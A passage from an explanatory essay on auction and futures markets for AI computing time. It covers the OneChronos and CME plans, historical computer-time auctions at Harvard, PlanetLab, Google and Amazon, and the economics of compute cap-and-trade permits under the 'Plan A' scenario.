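| Most valuable use | The firm's ($40,000 against $30,000) | The competitors' ($43,000 against $40,000) |
| Separate bids, firm stops at $5,000 a block | Competitors win; $10,000 of value lost | Competitors win |
| Separate bids, firm goes after both | Firm wins and gains about $10,000 | Firm wins and loses about $3,000 |
| Package bid of $40,000 | Firm wins | Competitors win; firm pays nothing |

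The last row assumes that the competitors bid their full limits, which they may not do. In the second case they can beat the firm only if their bids add up to more than $40,000, and each would prefer the other to pay more of that total. If they offer $16,000 and $22,000, they lose to the firm even though its use is worth less than theirs combined. Auction designers call this the threshold problem, and it tends to favour large bidders over small ones.

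Package bids are also hard to process. A week has 21 eight-hour blocks, which can form 2,097,151 combinations even for a single group of identical chips. Nobody would bid on all of them, but finding the best set of bids that do not overlap can still take a computer a very long time. This was one reason the FCC started without package bids. It allowed a limited form in 2008, when it sold frequencies that television stations had used.

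### What OneChronos would sell

Computers and algorithms have improved much since then. OneChronos already matches share trades with combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on combinations. Its daily volume in American shares had reached $6.5 billion by the time of the announcement. The compute market would use the same technology. Buyers and sellers would submit bids, and software would search for the set of trades with the highest total value.

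The product is chip capacity for a future period at a price fixed in advance. The unit in which that capacity would be sold is less clear. Silvia Console Battilana, who runs Auctionomics, said in Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* that the firm had spent much of its time "defining what is exactly for sale". Buyers usually think in tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, while sellers think in clusters of chips and periods of time. Milgrom said a building block connected the two but declined to explain it, calling it part of the "magic sauce".

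*The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes bids in which a buyer could ask for an uninterrupted stretch of time or agree to a break if somebody else urgently needed the data centre. The buyer could also state a preference for B200s, which are newer Nvidia chips, but accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money. AI agents would turn instructions in ordinary English into these formal bids.

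To see why such flexibility is valuable, suppose the AI firm would pay $42,000 for 7 hours on 1,000 B200s or $40,000 for 16 hours on 1,000 H100s, but does not want both. A second customer can use only the H100s and offers $30,000 for them. A third can use only the B200s and offers $25,000. If the firm had asked only for H100s, it would have got them, the third customer would have got the B200s, and the total value would have been $65,000. Because the firm named both options, the software can give it the B200s and give the second customer the H100s, for a total of $72,000.

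Buyers and sellers could also restrict whom they deal with. This would help a data centre that is willing to sell to loss-making AI companies but does not want to depend on too many of them. Auctionomics and OneChronos say participants would later be able to bid on bundles that include electricity and energy storage. An operator could then promise its power company to use less electricity at peak times, and sell any leftover chip time at the last minute.

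### Fixing the price in advance

The market would start with forwards, which are contracts between two parties to trade at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose a start-up needs 1,000 H100s next March and agrees today to pay $2.50 an hour for each. Thirty days of use comes to 720,000 chip-hours, or $1.8 million. If the going rate has risen to $3.50 by March, the start-up saves $720,000, and if it has fallen to $1.50, the start-up pays $720,000 more than the going rate. Either way, the start-up knows its costs in advance, and the data centre knows its income and can show the contract to a bank.

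A forward is only as reliable as the company on the other side of the contract. Futures deal with this risk through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties, guarantees payment and collects deposits from both. Futures are also standardised, so holders can easily resell them. CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, plans two such contracts, one representing a month's rent for an Nvidia H100 chip and the other a month's rent for an Nvidia B200.

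The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* explains that the contracts settle in cash against price indexes from a data company, Silicon Data, so nobody would receive any chips. If the start-up bought 1,000 H100 contracts at $2.50 and the index rose to $3.50, it would receive about $720,000, the amount the forward would have saved it. However, it would still have to find 1,000 chips. If its own supplier had raised the price to $4, the payout would also fall $360,000 short of its extra costs, because the contract covers changes in the index, not in a particular supplier's price.

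OneChronos and CME deal with the differences between chips in nearly opposite ways. CME averages them into an index so that everybody can trade the same thing, while OneChronos lets bidders describe which differences they care about. OneChronos' chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, told Axios in *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026) that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity" because it is not fungible (one unit is not as good as another), storable or transportable. The last point is only partly right, since work can often be moved to chips elsewhere even though the chips themselves stay in place.

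### No futures trading before 2027

Salmon reported in September 2025 that the partners were hinting at an imminent launch. Eleven months later OneChronos was still waiting for federal approval, according to Axios, although Littlepage expected the market to open before the end of 2026. The market therefore had no trading volumes to judge the idea by, and the $6.5 billion a day is all in shares. The partners had called it the first financial market for compute, but a company called Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it had auctioned GPU time earlier in 2025, and people have auctioned computer time since the 1960s.

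CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026. In September the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, extended its review by 45 days because it considered the contracts novel or complex, according to *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기* (정, 2026). In November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed similar contracts in the meantime. Trading cannot begin before 2027, according to *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！* (金融界, 2026).

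Several competitors are also waiting to launch contracts. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) announced futures with the data company Ornn in May (Larsen, Littman and colleagues 2026, *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*). It also plans a contract on an index of computing and connectivity adjusted for energy use, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. Nodal Exchange, which specialises in electricity futures, and the newer company Architect were still seeking approval in mid-November. Compute Desk, which supplies Nodal with price indexes, had just raised $45 million, partly to develop a way to deliver actual chip time under such contracts (Srinivasan 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

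Prediction markets have moved faster. Polymarket US filed yes-or-no contracts with the CFTC in August, including one on whether Ornn's H100 index will be at least $2.50 an hour on 15 March 2027, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards*. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that the CFTC was subjecting his company to a long review when another prediction market, Kalshi, already offered something similar (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Such contracts let people bet on the price of chip time, but they are a clumsy way to insure against changes in it, because the payout is the same whether the index ends one cent or two dollars above $2.50.

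Auctions of real capacity can begin before futures trading does. Fluence (2026), a cloud company, launched one in August in which a customer requests a reserved cluster of chips and providers compete to supply it. As in the Auctionomics and OneChronos plan, the winner delivers chip time rather than a payment based on an index.

### Would trading bring more investment?

Console Battilana says that a liquid market with futures will "expand investment, increase competition and rationalize AI demand". A market is liquid if people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. The argument is that a data centre takes years to pay for itself, and nobody knows what its chips will earn in two years. If the owner can fix some of the rent in advance, lenders take less risk and should charge less interest. A customer that can resell unwanted hours also has less reason to fear buying too many.

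This is plausible, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended a better financial market for compute, to give start-ups and academics access to it. But most of the people making the case would profit from the market. OneChronos would run it, and Milgrom sits on its scientific advisory board and owns part of Auctionomics. Don Wilson, who predicts lower capital costs in an article by Kutler (2026), founded the trading firm DRW, which backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the new contracts.

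Salmon goes further and doubts that the industry could raise trillions of dollars without some way of hedging. But the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025 without a futures market, and in August 2026 Nvidia's chief executive announced a $500 billion financing deal with six large financial firms. Hedging might have made that money cheaper or let smaller companies borrow too, but the industry could evidently raise large sums without it.

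Salmon's two historical examples are not very convincing either. He writes that oil exploration was short of capital until crude oil futures arrived in 1983. But American drilling had peaked in 1981, and it collapsed in 1986 along with the oil price. Futures can protect one company from a fall in prices by passing the loss to another, but they cannot make a bad well profitable. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, concedes that, for chips too, futures cannot make up for weak demand or badly spent capital.

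The other example is spectrum. Umair Javed of CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, told the Technology Policy Institute that mobile operators had invested more than $160 billion in upgrading their networks since the FCC began its recent series of auctions. But an operator cannot build a network on frequencies it has no right to use, so selling it a licence removes a legal obstacle to investment. A company building a data centre faces no such obstacle when it orders chips.

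### A standard unit and a few large sellers

In August 2026 the CFTC asked the public how exchanges should handle contracts on compute and received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC doubts whether compute is yet uniform, standardised or liquid enough to support futures. Prices for the same chip vary with the supplier, the region and the length of the contract. The unit is also unsettled, since a contract could be for an hour on a chip or for a quantity of tokens.

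Most spending on GPU time goes through private deals at undisclosed prices. The CFTC cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about how heavily the chips are used, but prices are also harder to find than they are for a commodity like crude oil.

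An index can use only visible prices. Some of these are list prices set by the cloud companies, and the rest come mostly from short rentals on a few small platforms. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 of CME's contracts, equivalent to 10,000 chips for a month. If the index rises by 10 cents, the trader gains about $720,000. If the index depends on a platform that rents out 500,000 chip-hours while the price is being measured, the trader could overpay by 10 cents for every one of them and spend only $50,000 extra. This gives the trader an obvious incentive to manipulate the index, although real indexes have some protection, such as combining several sources.

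Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that indexes based on short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, though he has a competing index to sell. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, considers compute futures useful in principle but has similar concerns. He points out that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand.

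Combinatorial auctions would avoid some of these problems, because buyers would receive the capacity they asked for instead of a payment based on an average. But the more specific the bids are, the less other buyers can learn from the price one customer pays. The price of 1,000 uninterrupted B200s in Texas from a supplier with good credit is not much help to somebody who wants 50 H100s in Sweden. The software could publish simplified prices for common types of capacity, but that would again require deciding which types to treat as equivalent.

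It would also do nothing about concentration among the sellers. An auction can find the best use only for the capacity that sellers offer, and the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute can decide how much to offer. A company with a quarter of the supply might hold some back to keep prices up. It might also stay out altogether, because sellers benefit when customers cannot easily compare prices, as Salmon acknowledges. He expects them to join anyway for the chance to compete for every contract in the world. When Upstarts Media asked which companies had signed up, OneChronos declined to name any.

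Nobody can store chip time, but this is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Electricity has the same problem, as the CFTC points out, and exchanges have traded electricity futures for decades. In much of the United States, grid operators also run daily auctions whose software accounts for the cost of starting each power station, so they already solve problems like the one with the two 8-hour blocks. These auctions are probably a better model for compute than the FCC's. But the grid operators own no power stations, publish their prices, and watch for signs that large generators are withholding supply. A private market for chip time would have to persuade its largest sellers to accept similar conditions.

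### What carries over from the FCC

The mathematics of bidding on combinations applies to GPU time almost unchanged. Two blocks of time can be worth more together than apart, just as licences for two neighbouring cities can, and the same software can compare all-or-nothing bids for GPU time or spectrum. The activity rule is less useful. It exists because the FCC's bidders can watch each other for weeks and hold back their own bids, which they would have no time to do in a market that collects sealed bids and clears them in moments.

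Most of the institutional setup around the mathematics of spectrum auctions does not carry over to compute. In an ordinary FCC auction, the state is the only seller, decides in advance exactly what and how much it will sell, and has no reason to keep any for its own use. A compute market would have many sellers who are also users, and a company with spare chips on Monday might be short of them on Thursday. The closest precedent is the FCC's incentive auction of 2016 and 2017, which Milgrom helped to design. In it, the agency bought rights from television stations and sold the frequencies to mobile operators. Auctionomics and OneChronos credit that auction with enabling television streaming, but this overstates its role, since Netflix had already been streaming for ten years when it ended.

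The FCC also sells long exclusive rights, usually for ten years or more with a good prospect of renewal, so the wrong company can hold a licence for a long time. John Leibovitz, a former FCC official, pointed out at the Technology Policy Institute that if trading cost nothing, the agency could give licences to anybody and let them resell to whoever valued them most. Auctions are worth running because resale is slow and expensive. A block of chip time that goes to the wrong buyer is over by the next morning, so each auction matters much less. Automatic matching is still useful, because there is no time to negotiate the resale of a block that starts in an hour.

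Compute may not need the most important spectrum reform. A panel of spectrum economists concluded that flexible use, not auctions, was the most important market-based change, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary, *The Economics of Spectrum Allocation*. Regulators once reserved frequencies for particular services, such as taxis or forestry, but later began to let licensees decide how to use them. Chip owners have always been able to switch from training a model to ranking advertisements without asking permission.

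The public revenue does not carry over either. Operators pay the US Treasury for spectrum licences, whereas a start-up's payment for chip time goes to whoever owns the chips, less the market's fee. A school that could not afford compute before would still have to outbid the start-up. To raise money from such sales or decide who could buy, a government would need something of its own to sell, such as time on public computers or permits under a legal cap.

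## Auctions of computer time that were actually run

Harvard auctioned time on a PDP-1 computer about a quarter of a century before the FCC auctioned spectrum. People wanted more hours on the computer than were available. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes how they bid for future periods in an artificial currency called yen. Researchers, Google and Amazon have since tried auctions too, so there is some evidence of how people behave when they have to bid for computing.

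### Yen for the PDP-1

Ivan Sutherland, who was teaching at Harvard, wanted important projects to have better access to the computer without shutting anyone else out, so users received more yen if their work was more important. They got the yen back once the time they had bought was over, so they could not save up for a big purchase. Suppose a researcher had 40 yen and a student had 10. On a busy afternoon, the researcher could outbid the student by offering 11 yen for an hour. At three in the morning, if nobody else wanted the machine, the student could have it for one yen.

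Because users got their yen back, the auction avoided the swings in use that monthly allowances of computer time often cause. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) notes that Harvard's users learned over time how to bid properly. The auction was evidently workable, but this does not show that it allocated the hours better than a sign-up sheet would have.

Sutherland left Harvard in 1968 after three years on the faculty, according to Harvard Magazine's *A Science Is Born* (2020). Research on pricing computer time faded soon afterwards. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), Shneidman, Ng and colleagues wrote that it faded because the schemes were complicated for the benefit they brought, and because the people who shared a computer mostly cooperated and answered to a single organisation. Researchers turned to scheduling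 software that kept the machines busy.

### Two auctions for researchers

By the early 2000s, universities were sharing computers that no single university owned. PlanetLab, a network for internet experiments, had more than 800 machines at over 400 sites by 2008. Each machine divided its processor time equally among the active experiments, which worked badly before conference deadlines, when everybody needed time at once. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues built an auction called Bellagio to deal with this, and another called Mirage for 148 wireless sensors in the ceiling of an Intel laboratory in Berkeley (*Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, 2008).

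Both auctions accepted package bids, so a researcher could bid for 64 sensors or nothing. Bellagio sold blocks of 4 to 32 hours up to a week ahead, and Mirage sold blocks of 1 to 32 hours up to three days ahead. Both used an artificial currency. In Bellagio, PlanetLab's member institutions started with 100 units for every machine they had contributed. In Mirage, which ran at Intel, most accounts started with 1,000 units and two local users started with 2,000.

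Bellagio opened in February 2005, received 23 bids from 13 organisations and closed that summer. Mirage received 322 bids in its first six months and was still running in early 2008. The two designs were very similar, but Mirage's auction was the only way to get a sensor, whereas every PlanetLab user already had a free share of each machine without bidding in Bellagio. Bellagio could at most triple a user's share of processor time, and many experiments were short of memory or disk bandwidth instead. Few researchers thought the extra share was worth the trouble of bidding.

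Mirage users' bids for an hour on one sensor varied by a factor of about 10,000. Although the currency was artificial, this suggests that some experiments mattered far more to their owners than others, a difference that an equal split would not have reflected.

*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, an earlier report by several of the same researchers, describes the usual pattern of use as "90/10", with a small minority of users doing most of the computing. Without some correction, heavy users would always be short of currency while occasional users accumulated it. Both systems therefore shared out the auction revenue among the accounts and taxed savings. Every four hours the tax took 5% of whatever an account held above its starting balance. An account with no other income would lose half of this excess in a little over two days, so users could save for a deadline a week away but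 not a year away.

About 10% of the bids for sensors came from users who could not wait even an hour for the next round. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (2007) reports that some users were unwilling or unable to accept the uncertainty of an auction. For them the researchers developed a "buy-it-now" option, which gave immediate access at a higher price.

Other users learned to exploit the rules. At first everyone could see the bids for sensors, so one user regularly offered 1 or 2 units when nobody else was bidding. The researchers then made the bids secret. Short jobs also crowded out long ones. When all three days were full, new time became available one hour at a time, and a two-hour job could take it before a four-hour gap had opened. The researchers therefore extended the calendar to 104 hours but required every job to start within the first 72, so even a 32-hour job could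 compete.

A cleverer trick was to exploit the way the software chose winners. Checking every combination of bids would have taken too long, so the software accepted bids roughly in order of price per sensor-hour, highest first. In April 2005 one user offered 1,590 units for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or 0.51 units per sensor-hour. A rival split a request for 97 sensors for 4 hours into three bids: 130 units for 40 sensors, 5 for 24 and 1 for 33. The bid for 40 sensors offered 0.81 units per sensor-hour, so it was accepted first, leaving too few sensors for the large bid. The rival's two low bids then won the remaining sensors. The rival paid 136 units for all 97, or 0.35 per sensor-hour, which was less than the losing user had offered.

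### Google's clock auction

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) reports on six experimental auctions that Google held among its engineering teams over several months. Until then, Google had used fixed prices, which gave teams little reason to leave a crowded cluster. In the market, teams received budget dollars and could buy processors, memory and disk space from the company or trade them with each other.

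A team first listed the bundles that would suit it, such as the same mix of processors, memory and disk in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay for any one of them. Google's software then ran a clock auction, in which the auctioneer announces a price for each item and keeps raising it as long as demand exceeds supply. The FCC has since used clock auctions for some spectrum sales.

In Google's clock auction, a small program responded to each new price for each team, which bidders normally do themselves. The program chose the bundle on the team's list that was cheapest at the current prices, or dropped out if that bundle cost more than the team's limit. The auction ended when demand no longer exceeded supply for any item, and everyone paid the same price per unit for the same item. With about 100 bidders and 100 items, the auction took a few minutes.

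Google used the starting prices, or reserve prices, to steer teams towards quieter clusters. For each item it set

p = φ(u) × c

Here p is the reserve price, c the cost of a unit, u the share of existing capacity in use, and φ a weight that is above 1 in overused clusters and at most 1 in underused ones. The weight rose most steeply near full capacity because Google wanted teams to leave packed clusters but had no interest in moving them between half-empty ones.

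Suppose a unit costs $10 and Google has 100 units to sell in each of two clusters. The crowded cluster starts at $12 and the quiet one at $6. Three teams want 60 units each:

- Team A can use only the crowded cluster and would pay up to $20 a unit.
- Team B can also use only the crowded cluster, but would pay no more than $15.
- Team C can use either and would pay up to $15.

Team C's program selects the quiet cluster at $6. Teams A and B want 120 units in the crowded one, so the price there rises until it passes $15 and Team B drops out. Team A pays slightly more than $15 a unit. Bundles are all or nothing, so Team B gets none of the 40 units left over. But it has learned that it could get capacity for less than half the price by rewriting its software to run in the quiet cluster.

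Google's teams responded in much this way. Most bids were for capacity in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Some large teams sold their capacity in crowded clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because moving would have cost them more. A central planner would have had to guess these costs. The teams also got better at predicting prices. Over three of the auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1%.

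Stokely and colleagues concluded that the auctions had significantly improved the use of Google's machines. The contribution of the bidding is harder to judge, because the reserve prices pushed teams in the same direction. A simple price list with higher prices for crowded clusters might have achieved much of this improvement. Stokely and colleagues expected the system to work like such a list whenever few teams took part.

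As price differences between clusters grew, teams also found ways to profit by trading from one auction to the next. Google responded by redesigning its internal budgets to discourage hoarding. In a 2015 description of Borg, its cluster management software, the company wrote that teams bought quotas at prices that reflected its plans for physical capacity. This sounds closer to a price list than to an auction.

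### Amazon's spot market

Amazon sold spare computing to the public for real money. Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues, in *The Price is (Not) Right*, call its spot market the first and, when they wrote, still the only large public attempt to allocate computing through changing market prices. A cloud company needs enough servers for its busiest hours, so many are idle the rest of the time. From December 2009 customers could bid for the idle ones, typically paying 50% to 90% less than the fixed "on-demand" price. In return, Amazon could take the servers back at any time.

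Amazon never published its pricing method, but its description suggested an auction in which every winner pays the lowest winning bid. Suppose Amazon has three idle servers and customers bid 8, 6, 5 and 3 cents an hour. The top three bidders each get a server and pay 5 cents an hour. If a new customer then bids 7 cents, the customer who bid 5 loses the server, perhaps in the middle of a job, and the price rises to 6 cents.

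Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, doubted that customers' bids usually set the spot prices. They studied 64 price histories, mainly from the first half of 2010, covering different servers, regions and operating systems. Most prices stayed within a narrow band. As a fraction of the on-demand price, this band was the same for different Linux servers and for several regions, which would be a strange coincidence if independent customers had set the prices. Amazon's prices also lacked the weekly cycle seen in the use of other clouds.

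The researchers concluded that about 98% of the time the price was a hidden minimum that Amazon changed at random. If Amazon had ten idle servers in the example above and a minimum of 4 cents, three customers would get servers at 4 cents, and their exact bids would not matter. Bids set the price only in the other 2% of the time, when servers ran short. The researchers suggested that a moving minimum might protect on-demand sales and disguise weak demand, but they could not know Amazon's motives. Their evidence is indirect and covers only the market's early period, though a simulation with a random minimum produced price patterns similar to the real ones and one with a constant minimum did not.

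When bids did set the price, it could be absurdly high. One customer bid $999.99 an hour to avoid interruptions, expecting to pay far less. Data Center Knowledge reported in *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market* that the price then rose to $999.99 when demand used up the spare servers. Amazon later capped bids at between four and ten times the on-demand price.

In November 2017 Amazon stopped using bids to set spot prices. It now adjusts them gradually according to longer-term trends, and customers can still name a maximum price but don't have to. *SpotLake* (2022) points out that Amazon can interrupt a job even when the price is well below the customer's maximum, so customers can no longer use the price to judge how likely an interruption is.

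Amazon probably wanted steadier prices, like those Google and Microsoft already offered for interruptible servers, according to *Cloud Index Tracking* (2018). Irwin and colleagues add that the auction had a basic weakness, because customers who could easily switch had no reason to bid more than the on-demand price, which would usually get them an uninterrupted server. If they all bid close to that price, the discount would disappear. Outbidding also wasted some of the computing time Amazon sold, because interrupted customers had to repeat lost work. With a fixed price, a customer loses a server only when Amazon needs it back.

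The effect on what customers pay is disputed. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) cites research that found generally higher prices after the change. *Cloud Index Tracking* found no significant change in the average price across many servers, but it was published within a year of the switch. Customers did lose some control, because they could no longer bid higher to reduce the risk of interruption. The cloud company Rackspace brought back bidding in 2024, according to its own *History of Spot Instances*, which presents this as an improvement on Amazon's approach.

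### Why people keep proposing these markets

If high priority is free, everyone has a reason to ask for it, as *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* explains, and an administrator cannot easily tell whose job is really urgent. A market price makes users consider whether they need high priority. New proposals for markets still appear regularly, such as *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), in addition to the planned market for GPU time.

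Shneidman and colleagues, several of whom worked on Bellagio and Mirage, were hopeful about markets but listed obstacles that had little to do with auction theory. Users found it hard to predict how much computing they would need or to say what it was worth. Artificial currencies needed constant management. Processors, memory and disk space were awkward to sell separately because they depended on each other. The community had also never agreed on what the auction should achieve.

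Some of these obstacles are smaller in 2026. Commercial customers pay in real money, so their auctions don't need a savings tax. A company that sells AI services can also estimate what an extra chip-hour would earn, while a graduate student with a conference deadline had a much harder time valuing one. *The Rise of RaaS* predicted that software agents would buy computing for customers as prices changed, which is much more plausible with today's AI agents.

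Predicting demand is still difficult, although less so for training than for inference. A developer can plan a large training run months ahead, but it can less easily predict how many people will use its chatbot on a given evening. Choosing the unit of sale is also still a problem. In 2005 memory was useless without a processor, and now a thousand chips may be useless for a large training run without fast connections between them. A company whose service has to stay online will be as reluctant to depend on winning the next auction as the sensor researchers were.

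The old objection to auctions, that one organisation controls the machines, still applies inside the large AI companies. If two teams want the same chips, a manager can decide between them, so an internal auction is worth the trouble only if it leads to sufficiently better decisions. Google's experience suggests that it sometimes can, particularly when the teams know more about their own costs than the manager does.

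The lack of an agreed purpose matters mostly for public computers. Shneidman and colleagues contrasted their own situation with the FCC's, which had a mandate from Congress. A private owner can try to make money, but a university or government has to choose among supporting the most valuable research, giving newcomers a chance and covering its costs, and holding an auction does not settle that choice.

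### What the owners could do

Unlike the FCC, a computer owner can respond to high bids by adding capacity. *Incentive Engineering*, an early paper on computing markets, argues that this should keep the long-run price of processor time close to the cost of adding processors. If a chip-hour costs $1.50 to supply and sells for $2.50, owners have a reason to order more chips until the gap narrows. The institutions that hosted PlanetLab's machines earned only an artificial currency, so they had much less reason to expand. This helps explain why shortages there seemed to call for an auction.

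Chip production responds slowly, so an auction can still be useful during a shortage of several months. But an auction becomes harder to justify as new capacity arrives, and a price list is cheaper to run.

Owners could also offer computer time outside their own auctions. PlanetLab gave users a free share, which left the Bellagio auction with almost no bidders, and Amazon's on-demand price discouraged high bids in its spot market. Irwin and colleagues point out that Amazon, as the only supplier in that market, could also raise the price by holding servers back.

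All the owners except Harvard are known to have changed the rules once they saw how people behaved. Spectrum regulators also learn from their auctions, but changing the rules for the next sale does not let them take back licences they have already sold. Computer time is easier to experiment with because the allocations soon expire. Short allocations also give customers less protection, since Amazon did not need the bidders' consent to end the bidding.

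The artificial currencies gave owners power over who could win. Somebody at Harvard had to judge whose work was important before anyone could bid, so the auction followed a comparative selection. PlanetLab instead based initial balances on contributions. These balances ranged from 100 to 2,200 units, so the largest contributors could outbid the smallest from the first day. Amazon avoided such judgements by taking real money, which favoured wealthier customers.

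Goodman's civic compute credits would raise the same question if recipients could use them to bid for computing time. Before the first auction, a city would have to decide how many credits to give a school and how many to give a housing charity, and whether recipients could save credits. Intel's tax kept sensors available for active researchers, but the same tax would take most of a school's savings within a week.

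## Tradable permits for AI computing: Plan A and AI cap-and-trade

The owner of a crowded computer can respond to high bids by buying more chips. A government could prevent this by capping total compute and requiring a permit for every addition. Compute would then be limited, as radio frequencies are, but by a law that legislators could change. Under cap-and-trade, the government would divide the capped total into permits that holders could sell to one another.

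Two proposals from 2026 would apply this system to AI. The nonprofit AI Futures Project wants to slow AI down until it is safe, while Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Both take their method from pollution permits rather than spectrum licences, but the FCC also sells a limited number of rights to the highest bidder, and some of the problems are the same.

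### Plan A's permits

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario, in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

The agreement depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says the scenario's authors expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, partly from sales records. New chips would go only to data centres that both countries can inspect. Factories and buyers would have to register and accept inspections, rules that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Phones and laptops would stay outside the system unless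 their production nearly doubled.

As AI and robots speed up the economy, the governments confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones. They also cap the growth of robot and compute production at fourfold a year. Permits to build robots or compute "are sold to the highest bidder and can be ...", according to a passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026).

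In 2032, the scenario's cap for the United States is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of computing power. The computing cap is about 250 times what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

The government pays out most of the permit revenue to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and rises to $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Adults in other countries except China receive an average of $1,200 a year at first. Astral Codex Ten gives different amounts for Americans, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, perhaps because of a different adjustment for falling prices. The dividend has to replace most wages, since only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and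 Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors.

### What a permit would cost

Suppose the government allows companies to build 1 million chips, each of which costs $30,000 to make. The chips go to the buyers who value them most. If the last chip allowed is worth $50,000 to its buyer, after electricity and other running costs, the permit sells for $20,000. In general

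p = v − c

Here p is the price of a permit, v is the value of the last chip the cap allows, and c is the cost of making that chip. A buyer who expects to earn $70,000 from a chip also pays $50,000 for the chip and permit together, and keeps the other $20,000.

If the cost of making a chip falls to $20,000, the permit price rises to $30,000. The same buyers compete for the same million permits, so they still pay $50,000 for a chip and its permit. Cheaper chips normally make computing cheaper, but under a binding cap the saving goes to whoever sells the permits.

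The permit price is a scarcity rent, which is income above the cost of supply, earned because the quantity is limited. The price of a spectrum licence is also a scarcity rent. Frequencies cost nothing to make, so an operator bids what it expects to earn from them after paying for masts, cables and staff. If masts become cheaper, it can bid more for the licence, just as a company can bid more for a permit when chips become cheaper.

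Spectrum rent and permit rent differ in what they cost the economy. When the government collects the rent on spectrum, the range of frequencies stays the same. Growiec and colleagues make a similar point about land, whose fixed supply is why economists often favor taxing it. A computing permit, by contrast, has a price only because the law prevents companies from building chips that would be worth more than they cost. The table shows what happens if the value of the last chip falls steadily as the cap rises.

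| Chips allowed | Value of the last chip | Permit price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $65,000 | $35,000 | $17.5 billion |
| 1 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20 billion |
| 1.5 million | $35,000 | $5,000 | $7.5 billion |
| 1.67 million | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |

Raising the cap from 1 million to 1.5 million would let companies build chips worth about $6 billion more than they cost to make, but it would reduce the government's revenue by $12.5 billion. A government that depended on the money, or voters who lived on the dividend, would have a reason to oppose a higher cap even if the extra chips were safe. Spectrum auctions create a milder version of this incentive, because a treasury can get higher prices by releasing frequencies slowly.

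It is also uncertain how much of the rent the government would collect. If chipmakers compete, chip prices stay close to production costs. But if buyers would pay $50,000 for a chip and its permit together, a dominant chipmaker could raise the chip's price from $30,000 to $45,000, and buyers would then offer only $5,000 for the permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* predicts that Nvidia will keep making large profits. The government could protect its share by setting a minimum permit price of $20,000, since few buyers would then pay more than $30,000 for the chip.

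Power companies could take some of the rent as well. Five billion H100-equivalents would draw 7,000 gigawatts at the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 used earlier for a data centre. That is roughly twice the average output of all the world's power stations today. Newer chips need much less power for the same work, but even a tenfold improvement would leave 700 gigawatts, more than the United States uses now. If electricity runs short before permits do, its price will rise until an additional chip is worth no more than it costs to make. Permits will then be worthless, and the owners of power stations will collect the rent.

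### A cap above current growth

A limit of fourfold annual growth would have no effect today, because computing capacity is growing only about 2.6-fold a year. Even the figure of 5 billion for 2032 is close to the current trend. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and if that total grew 2.6-fold every year, it would reach about 6 billion worldwide by the end of 2031. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI approvingly called Plan A the most accelerationist plan that anyone has yet set out in detail, which is understandable given these figures.

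The permits become valuable only if production would otherwise grow more than fourfold a year. Plan A predicts this on the assumption that AI and robots will soon be able to build more chips, robots and factories with little human labour. In its economic model, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 despite the cap. Windfall Trust considers the assumptions aggressive and says they leave out most economic frictions. It also cites work by Tom Cunningham and others, who found that AI's contribution to research was rising but still too small to keep accelerating progress by itself.

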